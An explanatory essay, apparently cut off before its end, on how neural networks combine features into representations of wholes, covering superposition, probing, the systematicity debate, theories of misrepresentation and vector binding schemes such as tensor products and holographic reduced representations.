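# Systematic errors in how neural networks combine features into representations of wholes

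## What are features, and what does it mean for a network to combine them?

One image shows a red square and a blue circle. Another shows a blue square and a red circle. Both contain the same four properties (red, blue, square and circle) and differ only in which colour goes with which shape. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than hand-written rules, may detect all four properties in the first image and still label the circle red.

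That mistake is a compositional error, meaning an error about a whole that is not explained by errors in detecting its parts. A whole is anything made of several features in a particular arrangement, such as an object, a scene, a proposition or a chain of facts. Researchers use the word "binding" for representing which features belong to the same entity, so putting red on the circle is a binding error. Sentences raise the same problem, since "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words but mean different things.

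### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers at one layer and position is called an activation vector, and its length is the dimension of the layer. A position is typically a word or word fragment in a text, or a small patch of an image.

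A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "is a city". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but that would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single neuron", and admitted that this is slightly circular.

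Most work on the inside of networks assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network encodes each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The idea goes back at least to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, an activation vector x is a weighted sum

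x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the input (zero if it is absent). To read a feature back, take the inner product of x and vᵢ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If all the directions are perpendicular, every other feature contributes zero and the answer is exactly aᵢ. An inner product is also just a weighted sum, which a neuron in the next layer computes anyway. Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to expect linear representations in the first place.

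Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for exceptions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. That seems right, and it means the sum above is a working approximation whose accuracy varies from case to case.

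### What happens when directions overlap

The cosine of two directions of length 1 is their inner product. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has the direction (0.3, 0.954), so their cosine is 0.3. A red square, with both features at strength 1, gives x = (1.3, 0.954). The reading for red is then 1.3 when it should be 1. A square that is not red still gives a reading of 0.3 for red.

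An error of 0.3 does no harm if later layers treat only readings above 0.5 as red. But if the image contains two features that each have cosine 0.3 with red, the reading rises to 0.6 and the network registers red where there is none. If the cosines are −0.3 instead, the two features lower the reading for an image that does contain red from 1 to 0.4, and the network misses it. This distortion is called interference. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the general case as the sum of the true signal, the cross-talk from every other active feature, and a residual for whatever the linear description leaves out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions spread evenly around a plane, where one active neighbour raises a reading of 1 to 1.31.

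Overlap alone can be corrected. With two features in two dimensions, subtracting the cross-talk recovers the original strength: (1.3 − 0.3 × 1.3) / 0.91 = 1. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear correction can recover every possible set of strengths, because the representation contains fewer numbers than there are strengths to recover.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not exactly perpendicular. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs on average, the networks stored four features as two pairs pointing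 in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. The single number is +1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. A ReLU decoder gets both right unless they occur together, when they cancel to 0 and "both" becomes indistinguishable from "neither". If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in one input in 10,000. So a network can pass every test on single features and fail on exactly the inputs that combine them. By the definition above, this is still an error in detecting parts, not a compositional error, although the two could look much alike in the network's outputs.

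The width a layer needs depends less on how many features it stores than on how many of them an input activates at once, and a crowded scene can activate many. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this remains true even if later layers must read the features linearly. But Shi and colleagues report that for one linear map to read back every combination of k active features, the width has to grow nearly as the square of k.

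### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activation vectors. They collect vectors for inputs whose labels they know, fit the classifier (usually a linear one) and test it on new inputs. The result can depend on which property they choose. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a network trained on records of Othello games. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling "mine" from "yours". A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In the one-dimensional example above, the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder is almost perfect.

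Researchers use causal interventions to test whether a network uses a feature. They change an activation inside the network, for example by removing it or replacing it with one from another input, and observe how the output changes. Shi and colleagues review an experiment that removed a French-detecting neuron from each of two models. Prediction loss rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters (adjustable weights), but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. The larger model barely depended on its neuron, even though that neuron also detected French.

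Steering is a causal intervention that adds or replaces a feature direction to change the network's output. In the best-known case, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in their language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and its answers drifted towards the bridge. Overlap between directions causes problems for steering too. If the directions for "red" and "square" have a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit of "red" also adds 0.3 to the reading for "square", and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions are rarely perfectly perpendicular in practice. Wattenberg and Viégas add that in several studies the direction that best predicted a behaviour was not the one that best controlled it.

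Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its first half turns the activation vector into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero coefficients. The dictionary can have millions of entries (one for GPT-4 had 16 million), but they may not match the features that the original network uses.

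### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

As described so far, none of these tools deals with arrangement. Philosophers and linguists address it with the principle of compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a language is compositional if the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole expression means. Systematicity is a property of abilities. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Compositionality would explain systematicity, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, observing systematicity does not prove compositionality.

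In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as theories of the human mind. They observed that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. In the networks of the time, units stood for concepts, and a connection between two units meant only that one sent activation to the other. Nothing in this design made one thought part of another, so a network could represent that John loves the girl without being able to represent that the girl loves John. The theory therefore does not explain why people don't have such gaps.

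Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered an obvious repair, building the roles into the features. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" still has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-patient leaves open whether Mary is loved or hated. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", can be added, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbol-manipulating computer, but argued that the symbol system would then explain the thinking and the network would only be its hardware. *Systematicity redux* puts the challenge as a dilemma in which a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing the rival theory.

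*Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some critics considered the supposed regularities of thought spurious. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a milder version of this argument, saying that people are also imperfect at rule-like generalisation and that the gap between people and networks is smaller than ever.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument makes no exception for networks that implement a symbol system. If it worked, it would show that those networks cannot represent structure either, which everyone agrees is false. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept is tied to fixed units. If many units together represent "John", their pattern can change with John's role. He pointed to existing models that represented "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" differently without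 a separate unit for every sentence. He added that this flexibility allows compositional representation but does not guarantee it, and a year later *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it generally unclear whether the proposed models met the challenge.

More recent replies appeal to networks' performance. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that a training method called meta-learning for compositionality lets a network match human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the resulting model struggles with rules even slightly outside its training distribution, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise denies that networks have reached human-like systematicity. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational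 Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that the 1988 argument concerned representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, since a network can handle a familiar word in a new sentence more easily if the word appeared in that grammatical position during training.

Chalmers's reply seems to refute the claim that networks cannot represent structure. It leaves open the weaker claim that nothing in their basic design forces them to, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained network does.

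### Why a plain sum loses the arrangement

A network has ways to keep arrangement. It can hold the parts at different positions, give each combination its own direction, or transform a part's vector according to its role. Simply adding the parts together in one activation vector is not among them. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck perched on a capybara, which gets the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. For the coloured shapes, with every feature at strength 1, the sums are:

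first image: (v_red + v_square) + (v_blue + v_circle)

second image: (v_blue + v_square) + (v_red + v_circle)

The brackets group the features by object, but a sum doesn't depend on grouping or order, so both lines are the same vector. This happens even without interference. If the four features have perpendicular directions in four dimensions, all four readings are exactly right in both images. But each image is represented as (1, 1, 1, 1), and no later layer or probe can recover from that vector alone which shape was red.

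## When does a representation of a whole count as wrong?

Suppose a network holds only the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) for the image of the red square and the blue circle, and someone asks it which shape is red. It has to guess, and about half the time it will answer "the circle". That answer is false even though every entry in the vector is correct. So a network can give a wrong answer about a whole without holding a false representation of it.

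### Four routes to the same wrong answer

At least four different things could lie behind the answer "the circle is red".

| Case | What the network holds | Compositional error? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed part | It reads the circle's blue as red | No |
| Missing arrangement | It reads all four features correctly but has no record of which colour goes with which shape | Yes |
| False arrangement | It reads all four features correctly and records red with the circle | Yes |
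| Unused arrangement | It reads all four features correctly and records red with the square, but later layers ignore the record | Yes |

The definition of a compositional error excludes failures to detect a part, but includes false, missing and unused arrangements of parts. Only a false arrangement makes the representation wrong. A missing arrangement is an omission, which does no harm when the network guesses correctly. If the network represents the arrangement correctly but doesn't use it, the error is in the answer rather than the representation.

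Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, similarly distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. She proposes three conditions for a network's activation vectors to represent a property. The vectors must carry information about it, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an individual vector to represent the property incorrectly. She also gives an experiment for each condition. To test for information, researchers train a probe and check whether it predicts the property on new inputs. To test for use, they remove the information from the vector, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, they edit the vector so that probes decode the true value, and check whether the output gets better.

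In her imagined example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher edits the activation vector until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, its error about the sentence came from an error about one word and would count as a missed part.

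The same experiments can distinguish the possible errors about the coloured shapes. If the arrangement is missing, no probe for it will beat chance over many images, and a measure of the information the vectors carry about binding will be zero. If the arrangement is false, a probe that works on most images will give the wrong pairing on this one, and correcting the pairing should correct the answer. If the arrangement is unused, the probe will give the right pairing, so the pairing will need no correction.

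The sorting is harder in practice because one activation vector carries information about many properties, so an edit to the pairing may also change an encoded colour. Harding therefore asks that probes for other properties give about the same readings before and after the edit, and that the output change as expected. For example, removing the pairing should split the network's answers evenly between "square" and "circle". If the network starts answering "triangle", the edit has damaged something else.

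The definitions are also hard to apply to the unused arrangement. If later layers never use the pairing, Harding's second condition fails, and for that task the vectors do not represent the pairing. They only carry information that an outsider could extract. To claim that a network represented the pairing and then ignored it, one has to show that later layers use it on other images.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third condition. She included it because she thought that representing a property helps to explain a network's successes, so misrepresenting it should help to explain the failures. The 2025 paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The unused arrangement supports this, because the network's answer is wrong even though its representation is correct. An explanation of an error therefore has to include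 what later layers do.

### A horse, or a cow at night?

Harding's experiments depend on researchers knowing which property they are looking for. A probe for "horse" gets its meaning from the labels in its training data, but it is less clear what gives a feature inside the network its meaning. Philosophers spent decades on the same question about brain states and found that the most obvious answer would make misrepresentation impossible.

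According to one theory, a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Because small foxes sometimes cause this belief, the theory implies that it means "cat or small fox" and is therefore true. The same reasoning applies to any apparent mistake, so no representation could be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, who four years later co-wrote the systematicity argument against neural networks.

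Defining meaning by information has a similar problem. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that a horse is present only if a horse is present. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. A successful probe demonstrates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information allows the state to sometimes occur without a horse, but it provides no reason to count those cases as mistakes.

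*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies the problem to neural networks. Suppose a feature fires (takes a high value) for horses, but also fires for a cow at night. It could be a horse feature firing in error, or a feature for "horse or cow at night" firing correctly. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that make it fire. This favours the second description, so a feature that is sometimes wrong will look like a feature with two meanings. For example, if the feature fires on 980 images of horses and 20 of cows in the dark, the label "horse" fits 98% of the images, while "horse or cow at night" fits them all.

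An apparent error may also come from the measuring instrument. A commenter on the dialogue gave the example of a "cat" feature from a sparse autoencoder that also fires for raccoons. The network's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the autoencoder's training may have distorted a detector that doesn't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites an error rate of 1.7% for probes that read the board from inside a network trained on Othello games. Those errors are similarly ambiguous, because either the network represented the board incorrectly or the probe misread a correct representation, and the error rate alone does not show which.

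### What would make the feature mistaken

One way to define error is by function. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan defines a thing's function by its history rather than its present abilities, so a thing can fail to perform its function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood helped its owner's ancestors survive. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not a function, because the noise did not help anyone survive. A network's history is its training. If training shaped a feature because firing for horses improved the network's output, then the feature's function is to fire for horses, and firing for a cow is a malfunction.

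This gives the intuitive verdict but relies heavily on the training history. If no training image showed a cow at night, nothing in training counted against firing for one. Another commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argued that the response to this cow arose in the same way as the response to any particular horse, as a side effect of useful responses to other animals. Fodor had made a closely related objection about teaching. If a pupil learns to apply a symbol to dogs and then, after the course ends, applies it to a fox, we could equally well conclude that the pupil had learned "dog or fox", since the pupil would have applied the symbol to the fox had it turned up a day earlier, during the course. A theory of meaning can't rule out that conclusion by appealing to the fact that the teacher meant "dog", because meaning is what the theory sets out to explain.

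This last point matters less for an image classifier, because the label on each training image records what the teacher intended. A classifier that outputs "horse" for a cow is wrong by the standard of those labels. Hidden features, however, have no labels, and training adjusts each weight only according to its effect on the final output. One commenter on the dialogue observed that, with enough components in a suitable arrangement, a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a jumble of unrelated things, such as horses, submarines and tarantula legs. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, likewise found no general justification for believing that a network's units or layers stand for individual aspects of the world.

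The first stage of a language model's training rewards predicting the next word, so a model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" is performing its function well, even though the statement is false. Harding notes that later training stages have different objectives, so there is more than one candidate for the model's function.

Fodor's own solution relied on one-way dependence instead of functions. He argued that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not, so the state means "dog". Critics replied that a microelectrode in the brain could trigger the same state whether or not dogs did. The objection also applies to neural networks, because steering switches on a feature directly.

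Even a well-established function can be too vague to determine what counts as an error. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which lets it catch flies and feed itself. Its detector might have the function of detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things, and whether the frog errs when it snaps at something inedible depends on which of these is its function. Millikan answers this by looking at what uses the signal, in this case the tongue mechanism. That mechanism feeds the frog in the usual way only when the signal coincides with food, so the signal means food.

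A commenter on the dialogue went further and proposed judging a feature by the predictions it leads to, without considering its function. Suppose the feature fires at the dim animal and leads the observer to expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability. Then the feature means "horse or cow at night". If it instead leads to a confident expectation of a horse, and a torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. This approach suits neural networks well, because researchers can intervene on a feature and see how the output changes. It requires outputs whose meaning nobody disputes, which a network provides if it answers in English or picks from a list of labels.

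The function and prediction standards give different results when later layers correct an earlier one. Suppose the cow at night produces a reading of 0.8 for "horse" and 0.9 for "horns", and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the "horns" reading from the "horse" reading. The result is negative, and the network never answers "horse". The "horse" feature malfunctioned if its function is to detect horses, but there was no error by the prediction standard. Prediction seems the more useful standard for explaining errors in a network's answers. Under that standard, a suspicious reading at one layer is only a candidate error until someone has traced its effect on the output.

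### What the parts settle

Wholes are in one respect easier to judge than single features, because their parts limit what they can be taken to mean. Millikan's theory helps to show why. A honeybee returning from nectar performs a waggle dance whose length and direction correspond to the nectar's distance and direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mapping rule that covers the whole family of dances. Under the rule, even a combination of length and direction that no bee has danced before has a definite meaning, and the dance is false if there is no nectar at the spot it indicates. History has to fix the rule, but not the meaning of each combination separately. This greatly weakens the objection that a case never came up in training.

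Suppose a network records pairings of colour and shape in a uniform way, and the record is right for nearly all images, but for the image of the red square and blue circle it records red with the circle. This record counts as wrong because "red", "circle" and the pairing all appear in many other images, where they have their ordinary meanings. Reading the record as "a red circle, or a red square beside a blue circle" would make an exception for this one image. A horse feature has no parts whose use in other images could fix its meaning in this way.

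The argument has two limits. First, if the red feature really means "red, or orange at dusk", every representation that includes it has the same problem. Second, the argument applies only to a compositional code, in which wholes that share a part have overlapping representations. In a conjunctive code, each combination has its own separate representation, so a unit for "red circle" is as open to reinterpretation as a horse feature.

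For some wholes, the parts determine the right answer. If a "dax" is defined as a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges, a network that correctly labels an image "horizontal", "oval" and "clean" but also labels it "not a dax" has produced contradictory labels. The coloured shapes are different because the same four features are compatible with both pairings, so one has to look at the image to see which is true.

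### How often should the whole be right?

Researchers usually can't trace every error through the network, but they can check whether it gets wholes wrong more often than its errors on the parts would predict. Suppose a network is given images of two coloured shapes, and it reads the colours correctly in 95% of them and the shapes correctly in 95%. If the errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, so it should be able to describe the whole correctly about 90% of the time. If it manages only 70%, errors in the parts account for about 10 points of the 30-point error rate, and the other 20 need another explanation.

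With more parts, the baseline is the product of all their accuracies. Ten parts at 95% accuracy each give a baseline of about 60%, so a poor score on a complicated scene is not by itself evidence of compositional errors.

With two parts, whether the errors are independent matters only when the shortfall is small. If colour and shape are each right in 95% of images, both are right in 90% of images when the errors never fall on the same image, and in 95% when they always do. A score of 70% is too low in either case. A score of 92% is above the product of the two accuracies, which is about 90%, but three points too low if the errors always coincide. With ten parts, each also 95% accurate, the possible range widens to between 50% and 95%.

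The parts also need testing on the same inputs as the whole. The one-dimensional network described earlier gets every part right on single-feature inputs, so using those scores would make its failure on pairs look compositional. Once the parts and the whole are tested on the same inputs, a search for compositional errors can start from the inputs on which every part was right.

The same shortfall can have different causes. In the example, the network gets both parts right in about 90% of images and the whole right in 70%. If the whole is never right when a part is wrong, the network mispairs the parts in about 22% of the images where it reads both correctly. This could happen because it represents a false arrangement in 22% of those images, or because it represents no arrangement in 45% of them and guesses between two pairings, which succeeds half the time.

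### An early test on trained networks

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They generated simple images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). For each of five image networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections, they trained linear probes on the output vectors to name the class and detect the parts.

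The researchers then ran four tests based on Fodor's later account of what concepts have to be, and the networks did well on three. When the researchers varied only one part, the networks classified the result correctly about 98% of the time. A probe for a part such as "vertical" also worked on classes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was about 75% when that data had only one class for each part, and higher with more variety. When the researchers removed the information about one part, probes could usually still detect the others.

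All five networks failed the fourth test, which checked whether the layout information was used to tell classes apart. Removing that information should have left the class probe unable to distinguish a horizontal class from the matching vertical one, but the probe still distinguished them far above chance. It was evidently relying on something other than what the layout probe read. Lovering and Pavlick suggested that the networks might represent a combination such as "oval and horizontal" separately, in addition to representing its parts. They also acknowledged that their removal method, which deletes only linear information, might have left some of the layout information behind.

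The networks may have used the parts in earlier layers. To test this, the researchers combined the part probes' answers into a class name at each layer and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a new probe trained to name the class directly. In most networks, classes became readable only after their parts. The two accuracies were close, with the direct probe often slightly ahead, so overall accuracy alone showed no shortfall.

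The agreement did not extend to individual images. If errors about parts caused the errors about classes, then whenever the part probe mistook an image's ovals for rectangles, the image should have been assigned to the matching rectangle class. This mostly did not happen before the final layer, except possibly in one of the five networks. Suppose 98 of 1,000 images have a misread part and 98 get the wrong class, but only 10 are in both groups. The two error rates are identical, but 88 images have every part right and the class wrong. Lovering and Pavlick called their result inconclusive, because two probes that both fail to tell ovals from rectangles may each be guessing, and will then disagree by chance.

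A group of 150 people also did the naming task, and their majority answer was right 63% of the time. People's mistakes were easier to trace. For instance, they regularly confused "gix" with "gip" because they found clean and fuzzy edges hard to tell apart, so this error counts as a missed part.

The experiment could not have revealed binding errors because, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge, its classes are plain conjunctions of parts, with no arrangement for a network to get wrong. A network that added up the directions for "oval", "horizontal" and "clean" would still have had all the information it needed to identify a dax.

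## By what schemes can vectors for parts be joined into a vector for a whole?

A network that only adds up the four features can't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed methods for combining vectors into three families, which use matrices, products of vectors, or references from one position to another. A network can also do without any of these by having a separate detector for every combination of features, which is a cruder method.

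### A detector for every combination

In this conjunctive code, the two images activate entirely different units. Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations* that such a code can represent any set of objects, and that a later neuron can respond to any selection of them, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A later layer can detect whether anything is red by summing the activations of the units for red squares, red circles and every other red shape. A probe can compute the same sum, so it will find "red" in a network that has no separate feature for red.

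A code with one unit for each combination of features needs many units. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes require 10,000, and distinguishing 20 sizes as well raises this to 200,000. The code also fails on combinations missing from the training data. A network trained without green hexagons has no unit for them, and its nearest unit might be the one for green pentagons.

Trained networks build some detectors of this kind, layer by layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced one in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a neuron in a middle-to-late layer detects cars by combining earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The neuron covers a small region of the image and has a separate weight for each earlier detector at each position in that region. Wheels excite it at the bottom and windows excite it at the top, so the weights encode the arrangement of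 the parts. The same network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over three layers before later neurons merge them. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training produced this structure, because detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier.

A neuron like the car detector can still make errors, because it computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU. Suppose windows, body and wheels normally contribute 1 each, and the neuron subtracts 2 from the total. A complete car gives 1, and any two parts give 0. But if very prominent wheels contribute 2.5, wheels and windows give 1.5 without any car body. The sum also doesn't depend on whether the parts belong to one object, so a shop's windows above a row of parked bicycles might activate the neuron.

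In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than using another dedicated car neuron. This is called superposition, and Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

### Why composition competes with superposition

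That condition is an instance of a general trade-off, which Olah explains using Thorpe's 1989 codes for coloured shapes. The "local" code has a neuron for every combination of colour and shape. The "semi-local" code uses composition, with a neuron for each colour and each shape, and represents an object by switching on one of each. The "highly distributed" code uses an extreme form of superposition, in which each coloured shape has an arbitrary pattern across a few neurons.

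Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, enough to represent every combination of four features, or 16 coloured shapes shown one at a time. With the coloured shapes, no pattern is left to represent two objects at once. For example, if a red square is 0011 and a blue circle is 0110, switching on the neurons for both gives 0111, which already represents a different coloured shape. In general, m neurons can represent about m features that combine freely, or exponentially many items that never occur together.

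Since most features are rare, a network can mix the two strategies. In Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code, for example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square.

Such a code still loses the pairing when there are two objects. Recording it means storing more distinctions in the same number of neurons.

### A matrix for each slot

Additive matrix binding does this by transforming each part before adding it. For two parts x and y, the combined vector is

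r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. Each matrix defines a slot, such as "colour of the square" or "colour of the circle". The first image becomes A·red + B·blue and the swapped image becomes A·blue + B·red, which are normally different vectors. To check whether the square is red, take the inner product of r with A·red.

This reading is reliable only if the vectors have enough dimensions. Take red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), let A leave vectors unchanged, and let B rotate them by 45 degrees. Then B·blue is (−0.71, 0.71), and the red square and blue circle give r = A·red + B·blue = (0.29, 0.71). The reading is 0.29 for a red square and 0.71 for a blue square, so the network would classify the square as blue, even though r differs from the vector for the swapped image, (0.71, 1.71). With four dimensions, A can put the square's colour in the first two entries and B can put the circle's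 colour in the last two. The original and swapped images then become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and every reading is exact.

Several slots can also share the same dimensions instead of having separate entries. Wattenberg and Viégas note that if A and B are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, A·red and B·red will be nearly perpendicular, as will the vectors for most other pairs of slot and feature. Each additional slot still adds interference. The same matrix A applies to every colour, so a network that has a vector for green can represent a green square without ever having seen one.

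The scheme also extends to nested structures. If a parent node in a tree is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its children, applying the rule again multiplies each grandchild by a product such as M₁M₂ or M₂M₁, depending on its place. These products normally differ, so the sum preserves the shape of the tree.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, seem well suited to additive binding because each of their attention heads multiplies information from other positions by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current vector. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is inexact, because these matrices discard some dimensions and different heads' matrices are not guaranteed to be nearly perpendicular. If networks bind this way, a feature dictionary may contain several copies of "red", one per slot.

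### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying vectors instead. His tensor product representations divide a whole into elements, called fillers, and the places they occupy, called roles. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject. The scheme binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a matrix called the outer product, written filler ⊗ role. The sum of these matrices represents the whole.

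For the coloured shapes, let the shapes be fillers and the colours be roles. Take square = (1, 0), circle = (0, 1), red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1). With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the two images are:

first image: square ⊗ red + circle ⊗ blue = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

swapped image: square ⊗ blue + circle ⊗ red = [0 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for red, which means taking the inner product of each row with (1, 0), gives the vector for the red shape. The result is (1, 0), the square, for the first image and (0, 1), the circle, for the swapped image.

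If blue is instead (0.6, 0.8), the two colours overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. The first image becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and reading it with red gives (1, 0.6), which is the square plus 0.6 of the circle. A later layer that picks the stronger shape will still output "square". But if the blue circle is larger and the network encodes it at strength 2, the matrix is [1 0; 1.2 1.6], the reading is (1, 1.2), and the output is "circle". The matrix still contains the correct pairing, so this binding error comes from how the later layer reads it.

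A better reading vector recovers that pairing. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with red and 0 with blue, and multiplying the matrix by it gives (1, 0), the square alone. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that such vectors always exist if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Similar roles are still harder to separate in practice, because they require a longer reading vector, which amplifies any noise in the matrix in proportion to its length. The reading vector has length 1.25 here, but would need length 3.2 if the colours had a cosine of 0.95. With a third colour in the same two dimensions, no vector can have an inner product of 0 with both of the other colours and still read red.

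These readings are linear because the role is fixed in advance. A single probe that must find the role of any filler may need to multiply entries of the activation vector together. In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) therefore used both linear and quadratic probes to look for binding in language models.

Tensor products transfer to new pairs as easily as additive binding does, but they are large. If a hundred colours and a hundred shapes all have perpendicular vectors, the matrix has 10,000 entries, as many as if each combination had its own detector. Compressing the colours and the shapes into 20 dimensions each reduces this to 400 entries, but their vectors then overlap.

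### Plate's compressed products

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, introduced in 1991, keep the product the same length as the vectors being combined. They use circular convolution, which sums the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For two-dimensional vectors (a, b) and (c, d), the result is (ac + bd, ad + bc).

With the original perpendicular colour vectors, the red square and blue circle now give (2, 0), and the swapped image gives (0, 2). The compression keeps these two images distinct, but it gives some other images the same vector. A red square alone and a blue circle alone, for example, both give (1, 0).

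Long random vectors make such collisions unlikely, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An operation called circular correlation uses the vector for red to recover an approximate vector for the shape bound to it, with added noise from the other pairs. The system then picks the most similar vector from a list of known shapes. If the noise is too strong, the system outputs a noise-free vector for the wrong shape.

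Convolution also ignores the order of its inputs, as *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) shows in a table of eleven such systems. Binding "duck" directly to "capybara" therefore gives the same vector whichever animal is on top. To record the arrangement, one has to bind each animal to a role such as "upper" or "lower" and add the results.

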